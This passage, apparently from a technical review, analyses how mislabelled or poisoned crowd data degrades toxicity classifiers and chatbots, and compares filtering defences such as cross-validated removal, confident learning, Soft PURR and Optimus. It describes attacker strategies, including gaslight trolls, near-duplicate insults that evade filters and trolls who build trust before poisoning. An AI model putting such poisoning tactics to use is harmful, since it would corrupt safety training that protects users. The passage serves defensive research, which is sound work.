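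The false labels also lowered the model's confidence relative to its accuracy. Its average predicted probability was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels and 24.3 points below it with 40% random errors. The theory predicts this squeeze in probabilities, but the training procedure probably contributed too, because it adjusted the model's confidence using some of the corrupted labels. A toxicity threshold chosen on clean data may therefore be quite wrong for a model trained on noisy data.

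Pretraining seems to give some protection. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences lost 19.5 points at the same 40% corruption, more than twice the loss of the pretrained model. These results come mostly from one run per setting, and a language model wrote all the messages and labels, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact figure.

Pretrained models can still memorize false labels if training goes on long enough. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) flipped about 40% of the labels in three standard sentence-classification tasks and trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa for 20 passes through the data. After one pass, estimates of the false-label rate made from the models were between 40% and 47%, close to the truth. Once the models had fitted the wrong labels, most estimates fell to between 1% and 12%. A developer who relied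 on these later estimates would conclude that the data was nearly clean.

Stopping training early is an obvious precaution, but it requires a way to tell when to stop. The commands Ju and colleagues released run training for up to two hours and end it sooner if accuracy on the validation messages stops improving. Because trolls corrupted the validation labels too, training may stop too late.

All of these experiments used errors that did not depend on the content of the message, or at most followed a fixed pattern between labels. But people make more mistakes on difficult messages. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT performed well with artificial label noise but much worse when the errors depended on the text. Careless contributors may therefore do more harm than simulated errors at the same rate.

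### When an attacker picks the examples

An attacker who can choose which messages to mislabel needs far fewer false labels to do the same damage as random flips. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) compares the two cases. In its random model, each label is wrong with a fixed probability. In its malicious model, an adversary has that same probability of being able to replace each example with anything at all. The adversary knows the correct rule, the learning algorithm and the examples it has received so far.

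"Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors" proves that a learner in the malicious model can guarantee an error below ε on each class only if the adversary controls less than ε / (1 + ε) of the examples. For an error below 10%, the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1%. More data, more computing power and better algorithms do not raise this limit.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. On one hypothetical forum, "Bless your heart" is a veiled insult and "Get out of here" is a friendly expression of surprise. Of every 100 unsafe messages, 90 are plain insults and 10 are "Bless your heart". Of every 100 safe messages, 90 are small talk and 10 are "Get out of here". On a second forum, the two phrases have swapped meanings and everything else is the same.

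On the first forum, a troll adds ten copies of "Get out of here" marked unsafe and ten of "Bless your heart" marked safe. On the second, a troll adds the same 20 messages with the labels swapped. Both developers end up with the same 220 examples: 90 plain insults marked unsafe, 90 pieces of small talk marked safe, and ten copies of each phrase under each label. Each troll supplied 20 of the 220, or 9.1%.

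No algorithm can determine which forum its data came from, so however it classifies the two phrases, it will get at least 10% of one class wrong on at least one of the forums. Randomly flipping 9.1% of the labels would not have this effect, because each phrase would still have its correct label about ten times as often as the wrong one.

This difference persists in later theory. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy under random noise at any rate safely below one half, but under adversarial noise the error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate. More encouragingly, Kearns and Li also show that, with a large enough sample, a rule that comes close to minimizing disagreements with the data will have an error below ε if the adversary controls less than ε / 4 of the examples. For an error below 10%,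 that limit is 2.5%, although finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

Even random errors become dangerous if the developer collects only one kind of label, because they need labels from both classes to average out. A forum with a "report abuse" button and no "this is fine" button collects only messages that somebody considered unsafe. Kearns and Li prove that a learner with only one kind of label faces the same ceiling of ε / (1 + ε) under random noise, if it knows only an upper limit on the noise rate.

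The trolls in SafetyMix fall between the two models. Plain trolls flip labels more or less at random, while gaslight trolls choose what to send. When half the contributors were gaslight trolls, far more than Kearns and Li's guarantees allow, the measured error was only 21%. Kearns and Li's limit assumes the most damaging attack on the most vulnerable mix of messages, whereas SafetyMix's trolls follow a fixed habit and the test leaves out the messages they target. An attacker who knew what the developer would test could do much more harm with the same number of accounts.

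### When trolls agree with each other and outnumber helpers

Suppose 20 people label the message "You're a fool", and 12 mark it unsafe while 8 mark it safe. Every other insult gets the same split, and every piece of small talk gets the reverse. These labels fit two explanations equally well. Either there are 12 helpers and 8 trolls who flip every label, or there are 8 helpers and 12 trolls, and "You're a fool" is a friendly message. A human reader can reject the second explanation only because they already know what the words mean.

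A method that relies on agreement between labels may sort every contributor into the right camp, but it cannot identify which camp is honest. If it treats the majority as helpers, it will do very well with 8 trolls but remove all the helpers when there are 12. This failure corresponds to a and b adding up to more than 1 in the balanced-error formula, which reverses the ranking of classifiers.

Consistency might distinguish helpers from trolls, but only if trolls label less consistently than honest people. A determined troll can be as consistent as they like. A troll who flips 80% of labels is less consistent than a SafetyMix helper, so the more consistent group looks like the honest one. But the same data could come from a consistent minority of trolls and an honest majority who get a fifth of their labels wrong.

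The share of trolls needed to make most labels false depends on how they label messages. If everyone sends the same mix of messages, trolls who flip every label must be more than half of the contributors, and trolls who flip 80% must be more than 62.5%. Lazy trolls, who are wrong 40% of the time, can't make most labels false even if they are the only contributors. Safe trolls, who label everything "safe", never reverse the ranking while any helpers remain, because helpers still sometimes label insults "unsafe" and never label small talk that way.

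Even a single gaslight troll account can provide most of the labels on one kind of message. In a crowd made up only of gaslight trolls and SafetyMix helpers, the trolls provide every label on subtle insults, however small their share of the crowd, because the helpers never send any. Even if a developer checks that most contributors are honest, trolls could still provide most of the labels on one topic or one style of abuse.

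A developer needs information that did not come from the contributors to break the tie. Trusted data, a set of examples with independently checked labels, can provide it. In the example above, a handful of checked insults would show which of the two opposing groups is honest. The pretrained network may also provide some information, because it was trained on ordinary text in which people use the word "fool". Without either source, the developer has to assume that helpers are the majority on every kind of message that matters.

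## Filtering the data message by message

Without trusted data, a developer can still check each label against the rest of the data. If most contributors mark messages like "You're a fool" unsafe, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and its prediction will conflict with a stray "safe" label. A message-level filter uses such conflicts to keep, relabel or drop each message, without considering who sent it.

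The classifier that does the checking must not have trained on the label it checks, because it may have memorized it, as RoBERTa and DeBERTa did when their training went on too long. Ju and colleagues avoid the problem with cross-validation, which has five steps:

1. Split the training messages into k parts, called folds. The commands that Ju and colleagues released use three, so each fold holds about 67 of the 200 messages.
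2. Set one fold aside, train a model on the others, and predict the labels of the fold left out. Repeat this for each fold, until every message has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.
3. Compare each prediction with the contributor's label. Where they disagree, either flip the label or drop the message.
4. Train a new model on the corrected training set and use it to correct the validation set in the same way.
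5. Train the final classifier on the corrected training set, with the corrected validation set deciding when to stop.

With three folds, this takes five training runs. The original validation labels determine when the first four stop, so false labels among them can still weaken the filter.

Near-copies of a message can also defeat the precaution. If a troll sends ten variations of one insult and marks them all safe, the model will have trained on about two-thirds of them whenever it predicts labels for the rest, and it may well label those safe too.

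### Flipping a label or dropping the message

Suppose a troll marks "You're a fool" safe, and the message is in the second fold. The first and third folds contain similar insults that helpers marked unsafe, so the model trained on those folds gives the message a 0.8 probability of being unsafe. If the developer flips the label, the final training set includes the message as a correctly labeled insult. If the developer drops the message, the false label is removed, but the training set also loses an example of an insult, which matters when only a few of the 200 messages are unsafe.

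When the model is wrong, flipping a label does more harm than dropping the message. Suppose an honest contributor marks "A doorstop would give better advice than you" unsafe, and the model gives that label a probability of only 0.2. Dropping the message loses a good example, but flipping its label to safe creates the same false label that a troll would have given. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling in general can introduce new errors as well as fail to correct old ones.

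The table gives the balanced error on SafetyMix for both versions of the filter and for soft bootstrapping, a third method explained below. Trolls make up half the contributors in every row except the first.

| Contributors | Untreated | Removal | Flipping | Soft bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Plain trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 20% | 28% |
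| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 17% | 19% |

Removal works best against the three types of troll who corrupt labels in both directions. Against lazy trolls, it halves the error, to within two points of the error under oracle removal. When there are no trolls, every label it removes is correct, so removal raises the error by one point, and flipping those labels instead raises it by two.

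Ju and colleagues also report that, against plain trolls, 57% of the messages the filter flagged were troll examples (its precision), and it flagged 68% of all troll examples (its recall). "Troll examples" most likely means messages with false labels, because recall against lazy trolls was 91%, which would be hard to reach if the term also covered the many messages that lazy trolls label correctly.

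On that reading, the two figures explain why removal beat flipping. Plain trolls give about 80 of the 200 messages false labels. The filter catches 54 of them and misses 26, and it also flags 41 correct labels by mistake. Removing the flagged messages leaves 105, of which 26, or 25%, have false labels. Flipping the flagged labels keeps all 200 messages, but the 26 missed labels and the 41 newly falsified ones make 67 false labels, or 34%, only slightly below the original 40%.

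By the same arithmetic, with 40 false labels from lazy trolls and a precision of 56%, removal discards 29 good messages but leaves only about 4 false labels among the remaining 135 messages.

Flipping did better than removal by two points against safe trolls and four points against unsafe trolls. This may be because flipping restores examples to the class those trolls had taken them from. When a safe troll labels an insult safe, flipping the label gives the classifier another insult to learn from, whereas removal discards it.

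### Soft bootstrapping

Flipping and removal are both all-or-nothing responses to a disagreement. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, proposed a more gradual method that needs no folds. At each training step, it replaces the contributor's label with a weighted average of that label and the model's current prediction:

loss = −Σ [β × t + (1 − β) × q] × ln q

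The sum runs over the two possible labels. For each label, t is 1 if the contributor chose it and 0 otherwise, q is the probability that the model gives it, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which makes it a score to maximize. When β is 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. When β is 0, the contributors' labels have no effect, and training only makes the model more confident in what it already predicts.

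The model rates the insult 0.9 unsafe, and β is 0.8 in this example. If a troll marked the insult safe, the blended label is 82% safe and 18% unsafe, and the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.91. If a helper marked it unsafe, the loss rises slightly, from 0.11 to 0.15.

The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds that the message is unsafe determines how far each label moves the model. This slope shrinks from 0.90 to 0.68 for the false label and grows from 0.10 to 0.12 for the correct one. About six correct labels now balance one false label, compared with nine in ordinary training. But this helps only when the model is already right. If the model rated the insult 0.1 unsafe, the same formula would weaken the helper's correct label and strengthen the troll's false one.

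Reed and colleagues warn that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional agent". In their test on handwritten digits, the best β was 0.95, which leaves the given label almost unchanged, and the gain over ordinary training was slight. A "hard" version, which blends in the model's top choice instead of its probabilities, worked better. On a test of recognizing emotions in faces, ordinary training was 85.3% accurate, the soft version 85.6% and the hard version 86.8%.

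Ju and colleagues tested only the soft version. It was the best of the three methods against safe trolls and did no harm when everyone was a helper. It hardly helped against master trolls, and with lazy trolls its error was three points higher than with no treatment. These results are averages over five runs, compared with ten for the other methods. The researchers also had to choose β using the small, corrupted validation set.

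### A model trained on the labels it checks

The checking model in cross-validation learns from the same corrupted data as the classifier it is supposed to protect, so the filter gets worse as the data gets worse. Suppose the checking model is wrong about a share e of messages, whatever their labels. It will then miss a share e of the false labels, because it agrees with them, and wrongly flag a share e of the correct ones. Ordinary training with plain trolls gives an error of 31%. A checking model with that error would catch 69% of the 80 false labels, or 55, and wrongly flag 31% of the 120 correct ones, or 37. Its recall would be 69% and its precision 60%, close to the measured 68% and 57%.

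For safe and unsafe trolls, the same calculation predicts a recall of nearly 80%, but Ju and colleagues measured 49% and 56%. In these cases, the model's mistakes depend on the labels. Data from safe trolls trains the model to let insults through, so its predictions tend to match the labels it should flag. With gaslight trolls, removing messages even raises the error.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found the same weakness in a collection of 400,000 document images. Many labels were wrong in a consistent way because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on them learned the mistaken convention and gave the wrong labels high confidence, so only human review could establish the error rate.

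Even when most labels are correct, the model's predictions will also differ from honest labels on messages that are hard for it to classify. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes how most methods for identifying influential training examples rely on the loss, then give those examples less weight or remove them. These methods have a similar problem, because a subtle insult with an honest label can have as high a loss as a plain insult with a false one.

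Dinan's results show how much damage this could do. If a developer used their model with standard training to filter the 300 offensive messages in the adversarial test, all correctly marked unsafe, removal would discard the 214 that the model missed, including most of the examples a classifier could learn something new from. Flipping would leave 214 subtle insults marked safe, which is what a gaslight troll supplies. SafetyMix has no honestly labelled subtle insults, so the one-point loss from removal in the helpers-only setting is probably smaller than the loss would be with a real crowd.

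Running the filter again with the improved classifier might catch more false labels, but it could also reinforce the first round's mistakes.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) also gets its predictions by cross-validation, usually with four folds, but replaces the fixed cutoff of 0.5 with a separate threshold for each label. The threshold for "unsafe" is the average probability of "unsafe" that the model gives to messages marked unsafe, and the threshold for "safe" is the corresponding average for messages marked safe.

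Suppose the model gives insults low probabilities of being unsafe because they are rare, so the threshold is 0.4 for "unsafe" and 0.9 for "safe". If someone marks a message safe and the model gives it a 0.45 probability of being unsafe, a cutoff of 0.5 would keep the label, but confident learning counts the message as a mislabelled insult because 0.45 is above 0.4. If someone marks another message unsafe and the model gives it a 0.7 probability of being safe, a cutoff of 0.5 would flag the label, but confident learning does not because 0.7 is below 0.9. The thresholds can therefore protect some honest labels on insults that the model recognizes only weakly.

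The developer also uses the counts to estimate how often contributors mislabel each class. The developer then removes the suspect messages and gives the remaining ones more weight to make up for the loss. If half of all insults had false labels, each remaining insult would count double.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find the label errors exactly even when the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. The proof requires that p + q be less than 1 and that the chance of a false label depend only on a message's true class. Gaslight trolls violate the second condition, as they did for balanced error. The checking model also still learns from the same labels it is used to check.

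In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021), people checked the labels that confident learning had flagged in several standard test sets, and on average 51% were wrong. This can't be compared directly with the 57% precision on SafetyMix, because precision depends on how common errors are. If 5% of the labels in a dataset were false, random selection would have a precision of 5%, and 51% would be about ten times as high. With plain trolls in SafetyMix, random selection would have a precision of 40%.

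Zhu et al. (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, report that directly fixing label errors in real datasets for training harmless language models considerably improved the performance of models trained on them. According to *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), correction is still less developed than detection. The paper introduces Relabeler, a system that does both.

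### Relabelling by language models

A large language model can check contributors' labels without being trained on them. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested this on reader comments from German online newspapers. Four experienced annotators relabelled 91 comments from a hate-speech test set, and in five cases they all agreed that the original label was wrong. GPT-4o, given a few examples, matched the annotators on the 51 comments where they were unanimous, but they disagreed on the other 40. They also marked between 18 and 45 of the comments as having too little context to judge.

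A developer could go further and train on the language model's labels alone. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop* (2026) compares hate-speech classifiers for TikTok trained on human labels with ones trained on labels from language models. The classifiers made an average of 2.13 false positives for every false negative with human labels, 2.15 with one set of GPT labels, and 3.23 with labels from a Qwen model. All the classifiers trained on language-model labels were more confident in their mistakes than those trained on human labels. This could be a problem for a filter that acts only on confident disagreements, because high confidence would be a weaker sign that the label is wrong.

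Model-generated labels can also add categories that annotators leave out. For example, a message may be both a threat and a racial slur, although its annotator recorded only one. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that good model-generated labels lead to better expected performance than the original single labels. A detector built this way outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek on the paper's three benchmarks, which cover 15 categories of toxicity. However, this evidence concerns incomplete labels and may not apply to the false labels that trolls provide.

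*Are LLMs Better than Reported* (2024) points out that a language model may repeat the errors in a public dataset if it memorized that dataset during training. New conversations with a chatbot avoid this problem. But if the language model's labels are good enough to overrule the contributors', the developer hardly needs the contributors' labels. The public then mainly contributes messages, and trolls can still choose ones that the language model tends to mislabel.

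### Training a chatbot with an imperfect filter

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a toxicity filter misses part of the bad data. It fine-tunes chatbots, which learn to imitate the replies in recorded conversations, so the danger is toxic replies in the training data rather than false labels. In one experiment, 12,000 of the 40,000 training examples had offensive replies. In another, 2,200 of 22,000 had subtler faults, such as agreeing with a toxic remark, expressing a biased opinion or ignoring signs that a user might harm themselves.

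The filter prompts LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, to judge whether it is safe to write the next turn of each conversation. If the model gives the answer "no" a probability of at least 0.5, the filter flags the conversation. Without training on labelled examples, the filter had an F1 of about 91% on the offensive data and 89% on the subtler data. Two widely used moderation services, from OpenAI and Google's Jigsaw, averaged 74.5% and 70%.

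Optimus keeps the flagged conversations but replaces each toxic reply with a safe one, either a stock apology or a reply that a language model writes for that conversation. After fine-tuning on this data, the chatbot trains on pairs of toxic replies and their replacements. This second stage, direct preference optimization, makes the replacement more likely relative to the toxic reply while limiting how much the chatbot changes from its earlier version.

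Cheruvu and colleagues then gave the chatbot 1,000 toxic conversations to continue and measured what share of its replies were toxic. The table shows the results for a chatbot based on LLaMA-2-Chat, with the filter described above and replacements written for each conversation.

| Training | Offensive replies | Subtler faults |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic data | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
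| Flagged examples removed | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Full Optimus | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Removing flagged examples left much of the toxicity in place even with a good filter. Replacing them worked far better. Flipping labels also keeps suspect examples, but it usually did worse than removal on SafetyMix. One reason for the difference is that the filter's mistakes do less harm with replacement. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless reply, Optimus substitutes another harmless reply, whereas flipping a correct label always creates a false one.

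The true toxicity rates are probably higher than the measured ones. The classifier that scored the replies caught only about 60% of toxic replies in tests, because the researchers had tuned it to avoid false alarms. The defence also made the chatbot somewhat worse at predicting replies in ordinary conversations. In the offensive experiment, the chatbot's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 6.22 with the defence, compared with 5.31 without it and 4.27 without toxic data.

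Cheruvu and colleagues also tried Optimus on a chatbot that keeps retraining on recent conversations, with automated attackers posing as ordinary users. When the attackers posted toxic replies throughout, the undefended chatbot responded toxically to 54.8% of toxic messages. An earlier filter reduced this to 18.1%, and Optimus reduced it to 0.6%.

Optimus can work with a very poor filter, but this depends on which faults the filter misses. The researchers weakened the filter so that it caught only 15% of one type of subtle fault. The chatbot's overall toxicity rate was 13.6% when the filter missed most biased opinions and 9.8% when it missed most replies that ignored risks, compared with 13.1% for a chatbot trained without toxic data. The rate was 46% when the filter missed most replies that agreed with toxic remarks, the most common type.

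## Judging contributors by all their messages

Suppose a contributor labels an insult safe and the checking model labels it unsafe. The model could easily be wrong about one message. But if its labels also differ from six of the contributor's nine other labels, carelessness or malice is a better explanation than model error. A contributor-level filter can use this evidence, unlike a message-level filter.

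Ju and colleagues tested three contributor-level methods on SafetyMix. All compare labels with the predictions of cross-validated models, as the message-level filters do, but they act on the disagreements differently.

### Dropping people, dropping messages, or weighing both

In contributor removal, the developer calculates what share of each person's labels differ from the model's. The developer then deletes everything sent by anyone whose share exceeds a threshold and trains the final classifier on the rest.

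Combined removal starts the same way, then runs the message-level filter on the remaining contributors. It can therefore delete the most suspicious labels of a troll who stayed just under the threshold.

Soft PURR gives each message a score that depends partly on the message and partly on its sender:

score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the sender's other messages)

Trust measures how well a label fits the model's prediction, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The developer drops the messages with low scores. The table shows how this could work for three invented messages, assuming trust is the probability the model assigns to the contributor's label.

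| Message | Trust in it | Trust in sender's others | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper marks a subtle insult unsafe | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Troll marks a plain insult safe | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Troll marks small talk safe | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Suppose the developer drops every message that scores below 0.4. With α at 0.5, the developer drops only the troll's false label. With α at 1, the developer also drops the helper's correct label, because the helper's good record no longer counts. With α at 0, the developer keeps the helper's label but loses the one label that the troll got right.

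The formula matches the message-level method when α is 1, but Ju and colleagues later write that α = 0 gives that method. Either the later statement is a mistake or their code swaps the weights, so anyone who reuses a published value of α should check which version it uses.

### Why ten weak checks beat one

A simple calculation shows how much a contributor's record can add. Its figures are illustrative, not from Ju and colleagues. The model is assumed to be wrong about a share e of messages, with mistakes that are independent of one another and of the labels.

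Helpers always label correctly, so the model disagrees with them only when it is wrong, at a rate of e. A troll who flips a share q of labels produces a disagreement in two ways. Either the label is false and the model is right, which happens at a rate of q × (1 − e), or the label is correct and the model is wrong, at a rate of (1 − q) × e. Together these come to

e + q × (1 − 2e)

When e is 0.25 and q is 0.8, the model disagrees with 25% of a helper's labels and 65% of a troll's. A disagreement on a single message is therefore weak evidence that its contributor is a troll. If the developer deleted every message whose label the model disagreed with, they would lose 25% of the helpers' messages and still keep 35% of the trolls'.

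Now suppose that each contributor has sent ten messages and the developer drops anyone with five or more disagreements. This removes about 90% of the trolls and about 8% of the helpers. The model is no more accurate than before, but its mistakes partly average out over ten messages, so helpers cluster around two or three disagreements and trolls around six or seven.

Dropping people with seven or more disagreements would remove only 0.4% of helpers but miss nearly half the trolls. Lowering the threshold to four would catch 97% of the trolls but also remove 22% of the helpers.

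Pooling cannot make up for a very poor model, because the gap between the two disagreement rates is q × (1 − 2e), which shrinks to zero as e approaches one half. The next table uses the same limit of five disagreements in ten.

| Model's error rate | Disagreement with helpers | Disagreement with trolls | Trolls dropped | Helpers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 74% | 97.6% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 25% | 65% | 90.5% | 7.8% |
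| 40% | 40% | 56% | 75.9% | 36.7% |
| 45% | 45% | 53% | 69.4% | 49.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 62.3% | 62.3% |

If the model's error rate is above 50%, its labels match the trolls' labels more often than the helpers', and the filter removes mostly helpers. A model could easily have an error rate that high if most of its training labels are false.

The sender's record can even outweigh the model's verdict on the message itself. Suppose half of the contributors are trolls, e is 0.25 and q is 0.8 again. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these chances that a label is false:

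| What the developer knows about the sender | Model disputes this label | Model accepts this label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 18% |
| Model disputes 2 of 9 other labels | 7% | 1% |
| Model disputes 6 of 9 other labels | 91% | 53% |

A disputed label from someone with a good record is far more likely to be correct than an accepted label from someone with a bad one. This also explains why a message-level filter tends to lose honest labels on difficult messages. The filter doesn't take the sender's record into account, so it deletes a reliable sender's disputed label even though that label has a 93% chance of being right.

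The model's mistakes are not independent. If a troll sends ten versions of one insult, the model will probably get all ten right or all ten wrong, so ten checks provide little more evidence than one. A developer can at least keep each contributor's messages in a single fold, so the model that checks them has not trained on near-copies from the same person.

### What the methods achieved on SafetyMix

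*BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that introduced the chatbot, summarizes the SafetyMix results for two crowds, one of helpers only and one in which half the contributors are plain trolls. These are the balanced errors:

| Method | Helpers only | Half plain trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% |
| Message removal | 5% | 19% |
| Contributor removal | 6% | 23% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% |

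Combined removal cut the error by 19 points and came within eight points of oracle removal's best result on any troll type. Soft PURR was three points behind, a difference that could be due to chance, and was the only one of the three that did not hurt performance when everyone was honest. *BlenderBot 3* concludes that methods which consider a contributor's behaviour work best, and reports the same pattern in deployment data.

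That conclusion needs a qualification, because contributor removal alone did worse than message removal, which the simple calculation does not predict. As shown in the previous section, a checking model with a 31% error rate would roughly reproduce the message-level filter's precision and recall. The table uses the same rate, and the limit of five disagreements in ten, to estimate what each filter leaves of 200 messages, 80 of which start with false labels.

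| Method | Messages left | False labels among them | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message removal | 108 | 25 (23%) | 19% |
| Contributor removal | 98 | 11 (11%) | 23% |
| Combined removal | 70 | 6 (8%) | 12% |

By this estimate, removing contributors should leave much cleaner data than removing messages. Removing contributors may have worked poorly partly because of the threshold. Ju and colleagues may not have used a limit of five in ten, and a more lenient limit would let many more trolls through.

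Another possible reason is that SafetyMix has only about 20 contributors. When a troll escapes removal, all of their false labels stay in the data, usually seven or eight. On average one or two trolls would escape, but in about one run in six at least three would, leaving more than 20 false labels. Message removal spreads its mistakes more evenly over the data. Combined removal limits the damage from an escaped troll by deleting the labels that look worst, which may be why adding the message-level step lowered the error by 11 points.

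The types of troll should also differ in how easily contributor removal catches them. Putting their expected shares of false labels into the formula, with e at 0.25 and the limit at five in ten, gives these predictions:

| Type | False labels | Expected disagreement | Expected share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or master troll | 80% | 65% | 91% |
| Lazy troll | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Safe troll | 10% | 30% | 15% |
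| Unsafe troll | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Gaslight troll | 100% | 75% | 98% |

The filter would catch few safe trolls, dropping 15% of them along with 8% of helpers. A developer could look for people who never mark anything unsafe, but about 35% of helpers with ten messages would also match, because they happened to send no insults. Unsafe trolls are far easier to catch from their labels alone. When only a tenth of messages are unsafe, a helper would almost never send ten unsafe messages in a row, so an account that labels ten in a row "unsafe" is suspicious.

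These predictions depend heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If a model were trained on safe trolls' labels, its predictions would disagree with even fewer of their false labels than the table suggests.

### People who are trolls part of the time

Removing contributors treats each person as either reliable or worthless, but most bad contributors are neither. A plain troll labels two messages in ten correctly and a lazy troll labels six in ten correctly, so removing lazy trolls discards 60 correct labels for every 40 false ones.

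In SafetyMix, discarding the messages that trolls label correctly appears to do little harm, because the helpers' messages contain much the same material. The loss would matter more if the deleted person were one of the few contributors writing in a particular dialect, or the only one reporting a new kind of abuse.

A person's behaviour can also change. Suppose somebody labels 40 messages honestly and then, after an argument on the forum, mislabels ten. A fifth of their labels are false, so a model with a 25% error rate would disagree with about 35% of them. No single threshold handles this person well, because dropping people above 50% keeps all ten false labels, while dropping people above 30% also deletes the 40 correct ones.

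The developer could judge each week's messages separately, which would isolate the bad week but leave fewer messages for each decision. Soft PURR and combined removal suit part-time trolls better, since both can keep some of a person's messages and drop others. But with Soft PURR, the 40 honest labels also raise the scores of the ten false ones. A patient troll could exploit this by first building up a good record.

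### The gaslight troll

All three methods fail against gaslight trolls. When these trolls made up half of the contributors, the balanced errors after filtering were 28%, 30% and 38%, compared with 21% without filtering. Oracle removal reduced the error to 5%, so the remaining data was good enough to train a much better classifier.

Everything that contributor removal deleted came from a gaslight troll (100% precision), and it deleted nearly two-thirds of what these trolls sent (63% recall). The filters therefore failed for some reason other than an inability to find the trolls.

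A recall of 63% is well below the 98% expected if mistakes were independent. If the limit was five disagreements in ten, 63% corresponds to a checking model that disagrees with only about half of the trolls' labels. That is plausible, because its only training labels for subtle insults come from the trolls.

The rise in error is much harder to explain. In a set of 200 messages, the helpers supply about 90 safe messages and 10 plain insults, all correctly labelled, and the trolls supply 100 subtle insults marked safe. Deleting 63 of the trolls' messages leaves 37 false labels among 137 messages, so the share of false labels falls from 50% to 27%. A classifier trained on this data ought to have an error between the untreated 21% and the oracle's 5%.

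Losing helpers' data may explain the results of the methods that also judge single messages. The untreated data has 190 messages marked safe and 10 marked unsafe, so the checking model probably misses many insults. If it misses half of the plain ones, a message-level filter deletes five of the ten correct "unsafe" labels, which are the most valuable labels in the set. But if contributor removal really had 100% precision, lost data can't explain its result, because it deleted no helpers' messages.

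Even if the surviving trolls were the most harmful ones, whose insults the model most readily classifies as safe, they should not do more damage after the others are removed than the whole group did before. The untreated data already contained their insults, along with 63 others like them.

The validation set is a more likely cause. Its 24 messages come from only two or three people, and Ju and colleagues filter those messages too. The reported precision may describe only the training data. If the filter dropped the one helper in the validation set who had sent an insult, no "unsafe" labels would remain. A classifier that marked everything safe would then get a perfect validation score, and training could stop before the classifier had learned to recognize insults. Even without a filter, twelve helper messages have a 28% chance of containing no insult.

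The errors could also come from a mixture of good runs and collapsed ones. A classifier that marks everything safe has a balanced error of 50%, so ten runs would average 38% if seven collapsed and three had errors of about 10%. A developer could test this by repeating the experiment with a clean validation set. If the error after removing contributors then fell below 21%, the cause would be how the developer chose between versions of the classifier. If it stayed near 38%, the cause would have to be something in the remaining training data.

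The test contains no subtle insults, so the filtered classifier may also have improved on those while getting worse on plain ones. But if nearly all of its errors are misses, a balanced error of 38% means it misses most plain insults, and a developer would have little reason to accept such a classifier.

### Learning from untrusted batches

Pooling messages by sender also has a mathematical theory behind it. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) considered a developer who wants to learn how people type from the phones of millions of users. Each user provides a batch of data too small to learn much from, and the developer doesn't know which small share of users are trying to sabotage the result.

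If every contributor sends only one message, the damage can be as large as the troll share, up to a constant factor. The following example adapts a short argument from *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) to a chatbot. Suppose a tenth of contributors are trolls and the developer wants to know what share of honest people's messages is unsafe. On one service, every troll sends an unsafe message and honest people send none. On another, a tenth of messages are unsafe among trolls and honest people alike. The developer sees 10% unsafe messages on both services, but the true share is 0% on the first and 10% on the second, so any estimate is off by at least five percentage points on one of them.

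If every contributor sends ten messages, about 65% of those on the second service would send at least one unsafe message. On the first service, only trolls send unsafe messages, so the figure cannot exceed 10%. The developer can easily tell the two services apart by counting the contributors who sent at least one unsafe message, even if the trolls make the overall share of unsafe messages identical.

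Trolls can still do some harm by staying within the range of ordinary variation. When a tenth of messages are unsafe, the unsafe share among honest people with ten messages each varies around 10% with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. A troll can exceed the average by two standard deviations, or 19 points, without looking very unusual. If a tenth of contributors do this, they raise the overall estimate by 1.9 points. Longer records reduce the harm trolls can do while staying hidden. With 100 messages per person, the standard deviation falls to 3 points, and the same strategy raises the estimate by only 0.6 points.

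Standard deviations shrink with the square root of the number of messages, which is where the general result gets its form. Let s be the troll share and n the number of messages from each contributor. Qiao and Valiant prove that a developer with enough contributors can learn the true frequencies with an error of at most a constant times

η + s / √n

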